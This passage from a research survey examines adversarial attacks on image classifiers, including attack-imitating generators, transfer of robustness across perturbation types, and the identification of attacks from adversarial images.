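Liu and colleagues then trained CDMA on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet and used it to attack VGG-19 and ResNet-50 networks on four other datasets. STL-10 and Caltech-256 contain objects, Places-365 contains scenes, and CelebA contains faces. With a budget of 16/255 and repeated sampling, the attacks succeeded 99.4% to 100% of the time and took 1.6 to 6.4 queries on average. With a budget of 8/255, they report success rates above 90% in every case.

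The result for faces is the most informative, because a generator trained on animals, vehicles and household objects can't depend on recognising what a picture shows if it also succeeds on faces. It may have learned which perturbations disturb local features, such as edges and textures, or it may have learned something close to a universal perturbation, like those of Poursaeed and colleagues. Comparing the generator with a single fixed pattern of the same budget would help to separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

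Liu and colleagues take CDMA's success on new classifiers and datasets as confirmation that clean and adversarial images come from two distributions, and that CDMA has learned the transformation between them. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because any attack, even one that adds the same pattern to every image, turns one distribution into another. They also trained CDMA only to turn clean images into adversarial ones, so they have no results for the reverse.

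On CIFAR-10, CDMA succeeded between 44.2% and 93.9% of the time against seven defences that clean or compress an image before classification. The rate was lowest against a defence that purifies the image with a diffusion model. CDMA beat every competing attack on six of the seven defences and came within one percentage point of the best on the other. Its perturbations therefore seem harder to remove, in most cases, than those of a query-based search.

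Liu and colleagues didn't test CDMA on a new attack family, and its clipping step would have made it fail such a test. If the diffusion model produced a picture shifted by two pixels, clipping would cut every large change in brightness back to ε, leaving only bounded pixel noise. Every output therefore belongs to the same family as the training data, whatever the network has learned. Even within that family, they don't report holding out one algorithm during training to see whether the model's outputs resemble that algorithm's attacks.

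Learning from pairs also requires running the attack thousands of times before training can begin. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, object that this dependence on paired adversarial samples may be impractical in real applications. To attack systems that recognise human movements, they use a diffusion model of natural motion to help change each recording. This model contains information about what real data look like but none about earlier attacks.

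### Unpaired translation

An earlier design discards the pairing. Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*, treated clean and adversarial images as two unmatched collections and adapted CycleGAN, a widely used method for unpaired image translation. Their system, CycleAdvGAN, trains a generator G that adds a perturbation to a clean image and a restorer R that adds a correction to an adversarial one. One discriminator compares G's outputs with real adversarial examples made by FGSM or BIM. Another compares R's outputs with clean images. The cycle loss covers round trips from both sides:

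L_cyc = E‖R(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(R(x′)) − x′‖₁

The objective has another term, which rewards G when the target classifier gets G's output wrong and R when it gets R's output right. G therefore learns from both the examples and the classifier's errors, which changes what the experiment can show about learning from examples.

Jiang and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and two on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

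| Target classifier | FGSM | G trained on FGSM examples | BIM | G trained on BIM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 6.1% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| LeNet-5 with dropout (MNIST) | 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 10.3% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 13.2% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 2.6% |

G did more damage than its examples in all eight comparisons. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the underlying distribution of adversarial examples, but a perfect copy of FGSM's distribution would leave accuracy about where FGSM leaves it. The extra damage more likely comes from the loss term that uses the target classifier, which trains G in much the same way as AdvGAN. A run without that term would show which explanation is right, but they don't report one.

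The generator's perturbations also transferred to a second classifier. On MNIST, FGSM examples made on plain LeNet-5 cut the accuracy of the version with dropout to 46.5%, while examples from the generator trained on FGSM cut it to 34%. Between the two CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM cut accuracy to 32.6% and the generator cut it to 23.5%. Generators trained on BIM examples lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points more than BIM did.

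The restorer did well on MNIST, where it raised plain LeNet-5's accuracy on FGSM images from 6.1% to 98.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the restorer reached only 54.8% for ResNet-18 and 43.8% for VGG-16, far below their clean accuracies of 85% and 84%. Jiang and colleagues claim that attack and defence strengthen each other in this design. However, their transfer results have asterisks instead of numbers for the restorer against G's own attacks.

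The CycleAdvGAN paper explains the transfer by measuring the cosine similarity between "successive" perturbations, which is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.31 for FGSM, 0.35 for BIM and 0.44 for CycleAdvGAN. The paper interprets this as a more stable direction from one step of the attack to the next. But FGSM takes only one step and CycleAdvGAN's generator G works in a single pass, so it is unclear which perturbations were compared. If they were perturbations of different images, the higher value would mean that G's perturbations vary less from image to image, which points towards a universal pattern.

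Of the four tests, Jiang and colleagues clearly ran the one on new classifiers and appear to have run the one on new images. They did not test on new datasets or hold out an attack family. They don't even report how a restorer trained on FGSM handles BIM, a different algorithm in the same family.

### What a cycle loss rewards

The cycle loss is meant to make up for the lost pairing by tying each adversarial image to one clean image, but it only rewards G and R for undoing each other. Suppose G adds the same pattern v to every image and R subtracts it. Then R(G(x)) = x and G(R(x′)) = x′, so the cycle loss is exactly zero, apart from pixels clipped at black or white. This holds for any v, whether adversarial, harmless or zero. Whether G's perturbations resemble real attacks therefore depends entirely on the discriminators and the target classifier.

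In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to translate between aerial photographs and street maps, using about 1,000 of each. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so a map without hidden information would not be enough to recover the photograph. Yet the trained networks recovered photographs almost perfectly from the maps they had generated. In one case, they restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, though the map showed only plain grey there.

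The first network had hidden the missing details in the map as a faint, high-frequency signal. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about 3 levels out of 256 to the map, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it could. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map also destroyed the reconstruction. They then used the process as an attack, and for almost any starting map they could find a change invisible to the eye that made the second network produce a photograph of their choice.

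They conclude that a cycle loss in effect trains one network to make adversarial examples for the other. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to control the second network, so it had become easier to attack.

This can also happen when neither side holds more information than the other, unlike with photographs and maps. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into another actor in the same pose, a one-to-one match, and CycleGAN was again very sensitive to faint noise. Adding noise to the translated image during training, so that a hidden signal would not survive, cut the sensitivity score from 6.5 to 1.1 and the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. A second remedy, an extra discriminator that must guess which of two images is the reconstruction, cut them to 2.4 and 23.6. The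 translations improved once the networks could no longer rely on hidden signals.

The problem could be worse for adversarial examples, because G is supposed to add a faint signal. Adversarial images normally contain low-level noise, so a discriminator is unlikely to reject noise that also carries information for R. R could then complete the round trip by recovering x from G's signal, without learning anything about FGSM. R evidently learned something else too, since it restores real FGSM images that G didn't make, but it could have learned to do this from the target classifier and the discriminators, without the cycle loss. Adding slight noise between G and R, as Bashkirova and colleagues did, would be a simple check, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one.

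### Scores in place of examples

Feng and colleagues' CG-Attack also fits a distribution of perturbations, but it needs no stored attacks. It uses a conditional flow, which could in principle learn from adversarial examples by maximising their probability. Feng and colleagues rejected this approach because a flow with several layers would need a huge number of examples, each of which takes a lot of computation to produce. Instead, they score perturbations with a surrogate classifier.

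For a perturbation δ within the budget, the adversarial loss is the margin by which the correct class y still leads:

L_adv(δ, x) = max( 0, s_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} s_j(x + δ) )

where s_j is the classifier's score for class j. Outside the budget the loss is infinite. The target distribution follows from the loss:

p(δ | x) ∝ exp(−λ · L_adv(δ, x))

The constant λ controls how much more probable successful perturbations are than failed ones. With λ = 1, a perturbation that leaves the correct class two points ahead is about 0.14 times as probable as one that fools the classifier. All successful perturbations are equally probable. Apart from λ, the formula now depends only on the classifier and the budget, not on the attack algorithm A.

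Training reduces the flow's Kullback-Leibler divergence from this distribution. The divergence is larger when the flow gives low probability to perturbations that work, so in theory training pushes the flow to cover all of them, which AdvGAN's loss doesn't do. But Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient from the flow's own samples, so regions the flow never samples don't contribute to its training.

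### Why transfer only part of the model?

The flow generates a perturbation in two steps:

z = μ + σ ⊙ z₀,  δ = g(z; x, φ)

The generator draws Gaussian noise z₀ and scales and shifts it to get z = μ + σ ⊙ z₀, where ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication. An invertible network with parameters φ then turns z into a perturbation suited to the image x. Roughly, φ determines what kinds of patterns the generator can produce, and μ and σ determine which of them it produces most often.

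For a new target, Feng and colleagues keep φ and relearn μ and σ. Different classifiers have different weaknesses, so a flow copied unchanged could keep steering the search towards patterns that fool only the surrogates. But relearning everything would take far too many queries, because φ contains most of the parameters. Keeping φ assumes that it comes out nearly the same for different classifiers, and they report a check of this assumption in a supplement.

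CG-Attack draws a batch of perturbations, submits them to the target, and uses the returned class scores to move μ and σ towards the more effective ones. It repeats this until a perturbation succeeds or it reaches 10,000 queries. It therefore needs more information from the target than CDMA, which uses only whether the answer was wrong.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, Feng and colleagues attacked four networks in turn, using the other three as surrogates each time. The attacks succeeded on 99.9% or 100% of images, with an average of 30 to 82 queries and a median of one. The first query is sent before the target has returned any output, so the pretrained flow worked without adjustment on more than half of the images. The averages are higher because a minority of images needed a long search. Targeted attacks needed much more searching, with medians between 421 and 621 queries.

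They then made the surrogates less like the target by training them on different images of the same classes. Success stayed between 98.2% and 100%, with medians from 1 to 41 queries. When the classes were different too, success was 98.2% on DenseNet and between 98.4% and 99.2% on the other three networks, and the median rose to 21 queries on all four. The flow's first guess now failed on most images, but a short search usually succeeded. This fits the reasoning behind partial transfer, though both halves of the split came from CIFAR-10, so the images were of the same general kind.

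Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service trained on unknown data, was a harder case. CG-Attack removed the top three tags from 85% of the images within 500 queries, compared with 70% for the best competing attack. The test used only 20 images, so this is a difference of three images.

Adversarially trained targets were much harder to attack. With ordinary surrogates, CG-Attack succeeded on 58.5% of images against a defended CIFAR-10 network and 63.3% against a defended ImageNet network. With surrogates that shared the target's defence, the rates rose to 64.3% and 72.1%, so what the flow learns still depends on the kind of classifier that scored its perturbations.

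A successor, *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), adds meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Combined with Square, an existing query-based attack, the new method (MCG) reached a 100% success rate on four CIFAR-10 networks, with averages of 30 to 58 queries and a median of one. The paper also tests other types of generator in place of the flow and concludes that the framework doesn't depend on the flow. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, MCG improved only slightly on CG-Attack. Its success rates were at most two percentage points higher, and it averaged 75 to 82 queries, compared with 85 to 102 for CG-Attack.

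CG-Attack comes closer than the other designs to a model of every attack in one family, because it defines attacks without reference to the algorithm that produces them. Its distribution covers any bounded-noise perturbation that fools the classifier, including those that no known algorithm would find. The same definition gives zero probability to anything outside the noise budget. This excludes most spatial distortions and strong recolourings, and more training or querying cannot change that.

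None of the experiments with CycleAdvGAN, CG-Attack, CDMA or deceptive diffusion withheld an attack family from training and then checked whether the generator produced attacks from that family. Such a test would also need a generator with no clipping step or noise budget that prevents it from producing those attacks.

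## Why might examples of one attack family not reveal another?

The experiments with stored attacks do not show what a generator would do if researchers left a whole attack family out of its training data. There is a simple reason to think it would never produce that family.

### The training mixture

A generator trained on several attack algorithms learns a mixture of their attack distributions, weighted by each algorithm's share of the data. If every algorithm changes each pixel by at most ε, a generator that fits this mixture perfectly will never produce an image outside that limit, which rules out almost every photograph shifted by two pixels. The generator could produce shifted photographs only if it fitted the data imperfectly, or if its architecture happened to favour them where the data don't determine its output. More examples from the same algorithms should make shifted photographs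 rarer, because they improve the fit.

This argument concerns only what the data determine, and networks routinely do things their data don't determine. Strictly speaking, the data don't determine what the generator should do with a new photograph either, because the training set contains no adversarial partner for it. CDMA still succeeded on new photographs, presumably because its network treats similar images similarly. An architecture could in principle extend attacks to new families too.

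Researchers can test how a generator handles new photographs and keep the designs that do well. They cannot use examples of bounded noise to test how it handles spatial distortions, because two generators could fit those examples equally well and behave quite differently outside the noise budget. If a generator did produce a new family of attacks, it would be through luck or something it learned elsewhere, for instance from pretraining on ordinary image edits.

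### A linear illustration

An invented example shows what the data can leave out. A classifier computes the score w·x from three input features, with w = (4, 1, −1), and labels an input positive when the score is above zero. The attacker wants to lower the score of a positive input. Besides the L∞ and L2 distances, the example uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

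Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the attacker's most effective single step under each distance. Under L∞, this is the FGSM step, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Under L2, the attacker moves along the gradient itself. Under L1, the attacker puts the whole perturbation budget on the one feature with the largest gradient. For a linear classifier, these steps are the best possible attacks.

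| Weights w | L∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | L1 attack, budget 0.3 | L2 attack, budget 0.2 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0, 0) | (−0.19, −0.05, 0.05) |
| (1, 4, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (0, −0.3, 0) | (−0.05, −0.19, 0.05) |

The L∞ attacks on the two classifiers are identical, so nobody can tell from L∞ examples which classifier they came from or which L1 attack would work. A wrong guess can make the L1 attack much weaker, because attacking the first feature lowers the first classifier's score by 1.2 but the second's by only 0.3.

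L∞ examples don't determine a spatial attack either. Swapping the first two features of the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), a crude version of moving pixels, lowers the first classifier's score from 2.1 to 1.2 but raises the second's from 1.2 to 2.1.

L2 examples are more informative because they are proportional to w, so they reveal the weights up to scale. Anyone who knows the rules for the other attacks could work those attacks out from the weights, but the examples don't contain those rules. A generator trained on L2 perturbations has no data showing that an L1 attacker should put the whole perturbation on one feature, or that swapping features is allowed.

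The linear classifier example probably exaggerates how little L∞ attacks reveal about a deep network. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a thousand L∞ examples contain no more information than one. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so thousands of different sign patterns could narrow down its behaviour a great deal, though they still wouldn't provide the rule for a new family.

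### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best reason to expect more from attack examples. It argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the correct class but can be reversed by small perturbations. Classifiers learn these patterns because they are trained to use anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

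Their definition starts with a feature u(x), any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[ y · u(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ can reverse that correlation:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · u(x + δ) ] < 0

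To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose some class t, then relabelled the image as t. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to people. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. When they chose t at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

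In a harder version of the experiment, all training images of a given class received the same wrong label, so what a person would see in them consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A model trained on them still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes that also holds for clean images.

Attacks may transfer between classifiers because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. A similar mechanism may explain CDMA's success on unfamiliar classifiers.

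In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a network trained against one ResNet to compute a separate perturbation for each image lowered the accuracy of four other ResNets by 39 to 56 percentage points. In those four, it reproduced 82% to 91% of the errors it had caused in the original ResNet. The attack transferred much less well to vision transformers, so classifiers of different designs seem to share fewer of these weaknesses.

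Some adversarial examples exploit blind spots that are specific to one set of weights and not shared by other classifiers. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the copies also respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 indicates a bug.

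A sizeable share of the successful PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier were bugs when budgets were small, but with larger budgets most attacks changed features that the copies also used. Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to transfer, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The classifier went back to the original label on 85.7% of them, whereas 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label. Much of what a generator learns from weak attacks may therefore be the quirks of one network.

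Non-robust features give good reason to expect generality across classifiers, but much less reason to expect it across attack families, because whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. A feature that bounded noise reverses may be unaffected by a rotation, and the opposite can also happen.

### A conflict between two kinds of robustness

Tramèr and Boneh prove that this can happen in an extreme form. In their data model, the class is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with probability above one half and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is Gaussian, with variance 1 and a small mean of η times the class.

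Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. For a positive input, the weak features then sum to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. An L∞ attack of size 0.04 shifts the sum by 400, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to about 2%, but it barely affects the strong feature. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature completely, but it changes the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

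In this example, no classifier can be accurate against both attacks. An allowed L∞ attack can lower every weak feature of a positive input by 0.04, and an allowed L1 attack can flip the strong feature of a negative input. The resulting inputs follow the same distribution, with a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features that average −0.02. Any answer the classifier gives is therefore correct for one attack and wrong for the other. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

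Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the spatial attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions, which hides it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. They note that such distributions are much simpler than real images, so the theorems don't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

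Their experiments on real images found a milder conflict, as well as poor transfer. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against L∞ noise kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Its accuracy under rotations and shifts was about 9% (calculated from their reported averages), compared with 5.9% for an undefended classifier. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L∞ noise.

Robustness transferred better from L1 noise to L∞ noise than the reverse. Training against L1 noise gave 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 71.0% from training on L∞ noise directly. Training against L∞ noise gave only about 19% accuracy under L1 attacks, compared with 66.2% from training on L1 noise directly.

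Tramèr and Boneh found that training on both kinds of attack worked better than training on one. But when an attacker could pick the worse of L∞ noise and L1 noise for each image, their best classifier reached 61.1% accuracy, about five percentage points below what they estimated was possible from separate classifiers. They then let the attacker combine a weakened rotation or shift with weakened noise, which cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A generator that perfectly fitted separate examples of noise and rotation would never produce such combinations, because its training mixture contains none.

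Robustness can also appear to transfer between attack families when it doesn't. On MNIST, the classifier trained against L∞ noise seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that follow gradients. But attacks that use only the classifier's decisions reduced its accuracy to 11.3% under L2 noise, compared with 8.5% for an undefended classifier. Its first layer had learned a threshold below which pixel values had no effect. Most MNIST pixels are black, so small changes to them stayed below the threshold and produced no gradient for an attacker to follow. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but has to find them without using gradients.

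### Robustness to unforeseen attacks

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied transfer on larger photographs. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, each at several strengths. The types were L∞, L2 and L1 noise, elastic deformation (a smoothed version of Xiao and colleagues' spatial attack) and noise added to an image's JPEG-compressed form. They tested every classifier against 32 attacks.

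Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Training on strong deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all four other attack types. Training on L2 noise worked slightly less well than training on L∞ noise against L∞ attacks, but better against every other type. Kang and colleagues tested a range of strengths because a classifier can seem to resist a new type of attack if researchers test only a weak version of it.

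Later that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for this purpose. It uses six attacks that developers shouldn't train on: L1 noise, elastic deformation, JPEG noise, simulated fog, simulated snow and striped "Gabor" noise. The score for each attack compares a classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieves. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as the best one trained against that attack.

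An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks. Training against L∞ noise with a budget of 4 out of 255 raised this to 42.3, so some robustness carried over. Raising the budget to 32 increased the score against L∞ noise from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average for the unforeseen attacks to 31.8. Heavy training on one attack seems to have fitted the classifier to that attack and made it less robust to the others. Training on L2 noise gave the best average, 50.7.

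In the paper's 2023 revision, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with eight main attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its score, UA2, is a classifier's average accuracy under the eight attacks. The table shows three versions of ResNet-50. The last column is DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training.

| Unforeseen attack | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, L∞ training | ResNet-50, L2 training | DINOv2 |
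|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG noise | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic deformation | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
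| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| **UA2 (average)** | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

Noise training helped noticeably against snow and overlaid rings but hardly at all against coloured polygons or Gabor noise. So the degree of transfer depends on which pair of attacks a researcher chooses. It also depends on the type of noise used in training. L2 training gave far more protection than L∞ training against JPEG noise, although both classifiers trained only on bounded changes to pixels.

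DINOv2 had the highest UA2 in the revision but only 15.3% accuracy under L∞ noise with a budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained vision transformer reached 57.1% under that noise but had a slightly lower UA2, at 25.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that adding other methods to adversarial training helped. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 version, UA2 was 37.3% with L∞ training alone, 15.0% with PixMix alone (a way of varying the training images), and 45.1% with both.

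Recent work outside image recognition has found a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), models that predict loan defaults performed almost identically under FGSM and PGD, whichever they had trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a text-message spam filter retrained on a narrow class of edits, such as inserted characters. Against unseen edits of the same class, the filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on all the attacks. It was still inadequate against attacks that manipulate the text's encoding.

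*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD noise with MalGuise, an attack that makes a few structural changes to a program. Training on MalGuise did not protect detectors against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently protect them against MalGuise.

### From classifiers to generators

All these experiments measure whether a classifier resists an unfamiliar attack. They are only indirect evidence about whether a generator could produce one, because the two tasks have different constraints. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem applies to a classifier that must give one answer to inputs that two attacks have made indistinguishable. A generator doesn't have to choose between the attacks, so it could learn both, lowering all the weak features in one sample and flipping the strong feature in the next.

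Transfer of robustness is also a poor measure of how much one attack reveals about another. In the linear illustration, an L1 example reveals only which weight is largest and its sign, while an L∞ example reveals the signs of all three weights. Yet on CIFAR-10, training on L1 noise protected classifiers against L∞ noise far better than the reverse, though differences in budget size may explain some of that gap. DINOv2's robustness to coloured polygons shows the same problem, since it can't have come from adversarial examples in the training data.

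The training procedures also differ. Adversarial training makes new attacks on the classifier as it changes, while an imitator like CDMA learns from a fixed set of attacks on a few fixed surrogates. A classifier can also become less sensitive to snow without representing it, by relying on features that the snowflakes leave intact, whereas a generator has to draw the snowflakes and put them where they cause an error.

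The classifier results suggest that attack families don't all exploit the same features. If they did, training against one should protect well against the rest, and it usually doesn't. A generator that has learned which features L∞ noise reverses has therefore probably missed many of the weaknesses that rotations or coloured polygons expose. Where robustness partly carries over, as from noise to snow, the attacks may share some weaknesses, but the noise examples still don't show what snow looks like.

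Kaufmann and colleagues' own attacks show what it takes to cross from one family to another. Each has the form

x′ = T(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where T is a rule such as "warp the image" or "add snow", and δ contains the settings that the attacker may adjust. PGD then searches for the δ that causes the most damage, just as it does for pixel noise. The same search works for every family once someone has written down T, because it can compute fresh gradients through both T and the classifier. A generator trained only on stored noise attacks has neither the new rule nor access to those gradients.

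## Do different attacks leave a common signature?

Researchers can also study adversarial images to work out how attackers made them. This is called "reverse engineering of deceptions", after a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that funded some of the work. The aim is to identify the perturbation δ, the attack algorithm A or the targeted classifier f from the adversarial image x′ alone. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) focuses on f, using a network that tries to infer the classifier's type of architecture, filter size, activation function and share of zero weights. Most of the other studies try to identify A or δ.

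If every attack left the same trace, a model trained on a few attacks would have a good chance of handling the rest.

### Telling attacks apart

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, attacked a ResNet-50 with five methods: FGSM, PGD with an L∞ budget, PGD with an L2 budget, the black-box attack Square, and a patch attack, which changes only a small area of the image but can change it by any amount. They ran each of the first four at four strengths, making 17 classes including the patch attack. They then trained a second ResNet-50 on only the successful attacks to identify the class.

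| Input to the second network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| Estimate from JPEG compression | 85.05% |
| Estimate from compressed sensing | 55.39% |
| Attacked image | 54.84% |

The JPEG method estimates the perturbation by subtracting a compressed copy of the attacked image from the attacked image. JPEG discards fine detail, so the difference contains much of the perturbation. Compressed sensing, which rebuilds the image from a random subset of its pixels, was hardly better than using the attacked image itself.

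The 99.4% is not very surprising, because FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, 250 small PGD steps change many pixels by less than ε, and a patch is confined to one area. For an L∞ attack, the largest value in the true perturbation also gives the attack's strength. The 85% is more informative because the JPEG estimate needs only the attacked image. Most errors involved weak attacks, and when Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker L2 settings, accuracy with JPEG fell to 72.1%.

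Measures of image quality did not separate the attacks, and PGD and Square tended to turn a given class into the same wrong classes. The network was therefore probably not telling the attacks apart just by how noisy an image was or which label it had received.

A trained network can estimate the perturbation too. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained one to reconstruct the clean image, then subtracted its output from the attacked image. A classifier then had to tell clean images and five attacks apart. On CIFAR-10 it was right 57.5% of the time from the images alone, and 94.2% of the time when it also received either the true perturbation or the estimate. On Tiny-ImageNet its accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

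Souri and colleagues trained the reconstruction network partly to help the attack classifier, so it could learn to add hints about the attack to its output, much as CycleGAN hid information about photographs in the maps it generated. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised an L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner slightly better from the network's estimate of the perturbation than from the true perturbation (74.1% compared with 71.6%). JPEG compression isn't trained, so it can't learn to add such hints.

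The same study found that different attacks disturb different parts of the target network. PGD and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner mostly disturbed the final layers. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary, mostly disturbed the early layers. So the attacks differ in more than the pixel patterns they produce.

*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 180,000 images from 13 attacks on three target classifiers, at varying strengths. Its system identified the attack correctly 80.1% of the time. It mainly confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner, which all make very small changes tailored to the image. Trained only on attacks against ResNet-50, it was 75.4% accurate on new attacks against ResNet-50, 73.6% on those against DenseNet-121 and 69.8% on those against Inception-v3. The trace an attack leaves therefore seems to depend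 much more on the attack algorithm than on the target classifier.

These results count against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that all adversarial examples could follow one distribution. If 17 equally common classes had the same distribution, no classifier could name the right one more than about 6% of the time, far below the 85% achieved with JPEG. If just two of the classes were identical, the highest possible accuracy would be 16/17, or 94.1%, which the network exceeded when given the true perturbations. Some of the 17 classes differ only in strength, but the 13 classes in *PRAT* are different algorithms.

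### Attacks missing from the training data

A classifier with 17 possible labels assigns one of them even to a new attack. Nicholson and Emanuele leave unknown attacks to future work.

In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) tested on attacks missing from the training data, but only on new settings of FGSM and PGD. For example, they trained on FGSM with step sizes of 1 and 3 and tested on a step size of 2. They estimated each setting by averaging the known values, weighted by the network's confidence in each, so an estimate could never fall outside the range used in training.

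The results were mixed. The root mean square error for step size was between 0.47 and 0.68, better than the 0.82 from always answering 2 if the three sizes were equally common. For the number of PGD steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the error was between 3.4 and 4.2. Always answering 12 would have given about 3.3 if those values were also equally common, so the network's predictions of that setting were not useful.

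Ambati and colleagues tested their system on attack algorithms withheld from training. It had to place each attack in one of three groups: gradient-based attacks, attacks that see only the target's decisions, and universal perturbations. It was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for familiar attacks and 33% for guessing if the groups were equally common. Some information about an attack's type evidently carries over to new algorithms. However, the groups are defined by what the attacker knows and whether the same perturbation is used for every image, not by what the attacker may change. The test therefore doesn't show whether noise attacks reveal anything about spatial distortions. The paper also assigns three of the attacks to different groups in its text than in its table.

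Researchers who trace synthetic images to the generative model that made them face the same problem. *Face-trace* (2026) warns that a classifier with a fixed list of sources may assign images from new generators to one of the known sources. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) distinguishes recognising that a source is unknown from identifying that source, and attempts only the first. It models the images of known generators and rejects any image that is improbable under that model.

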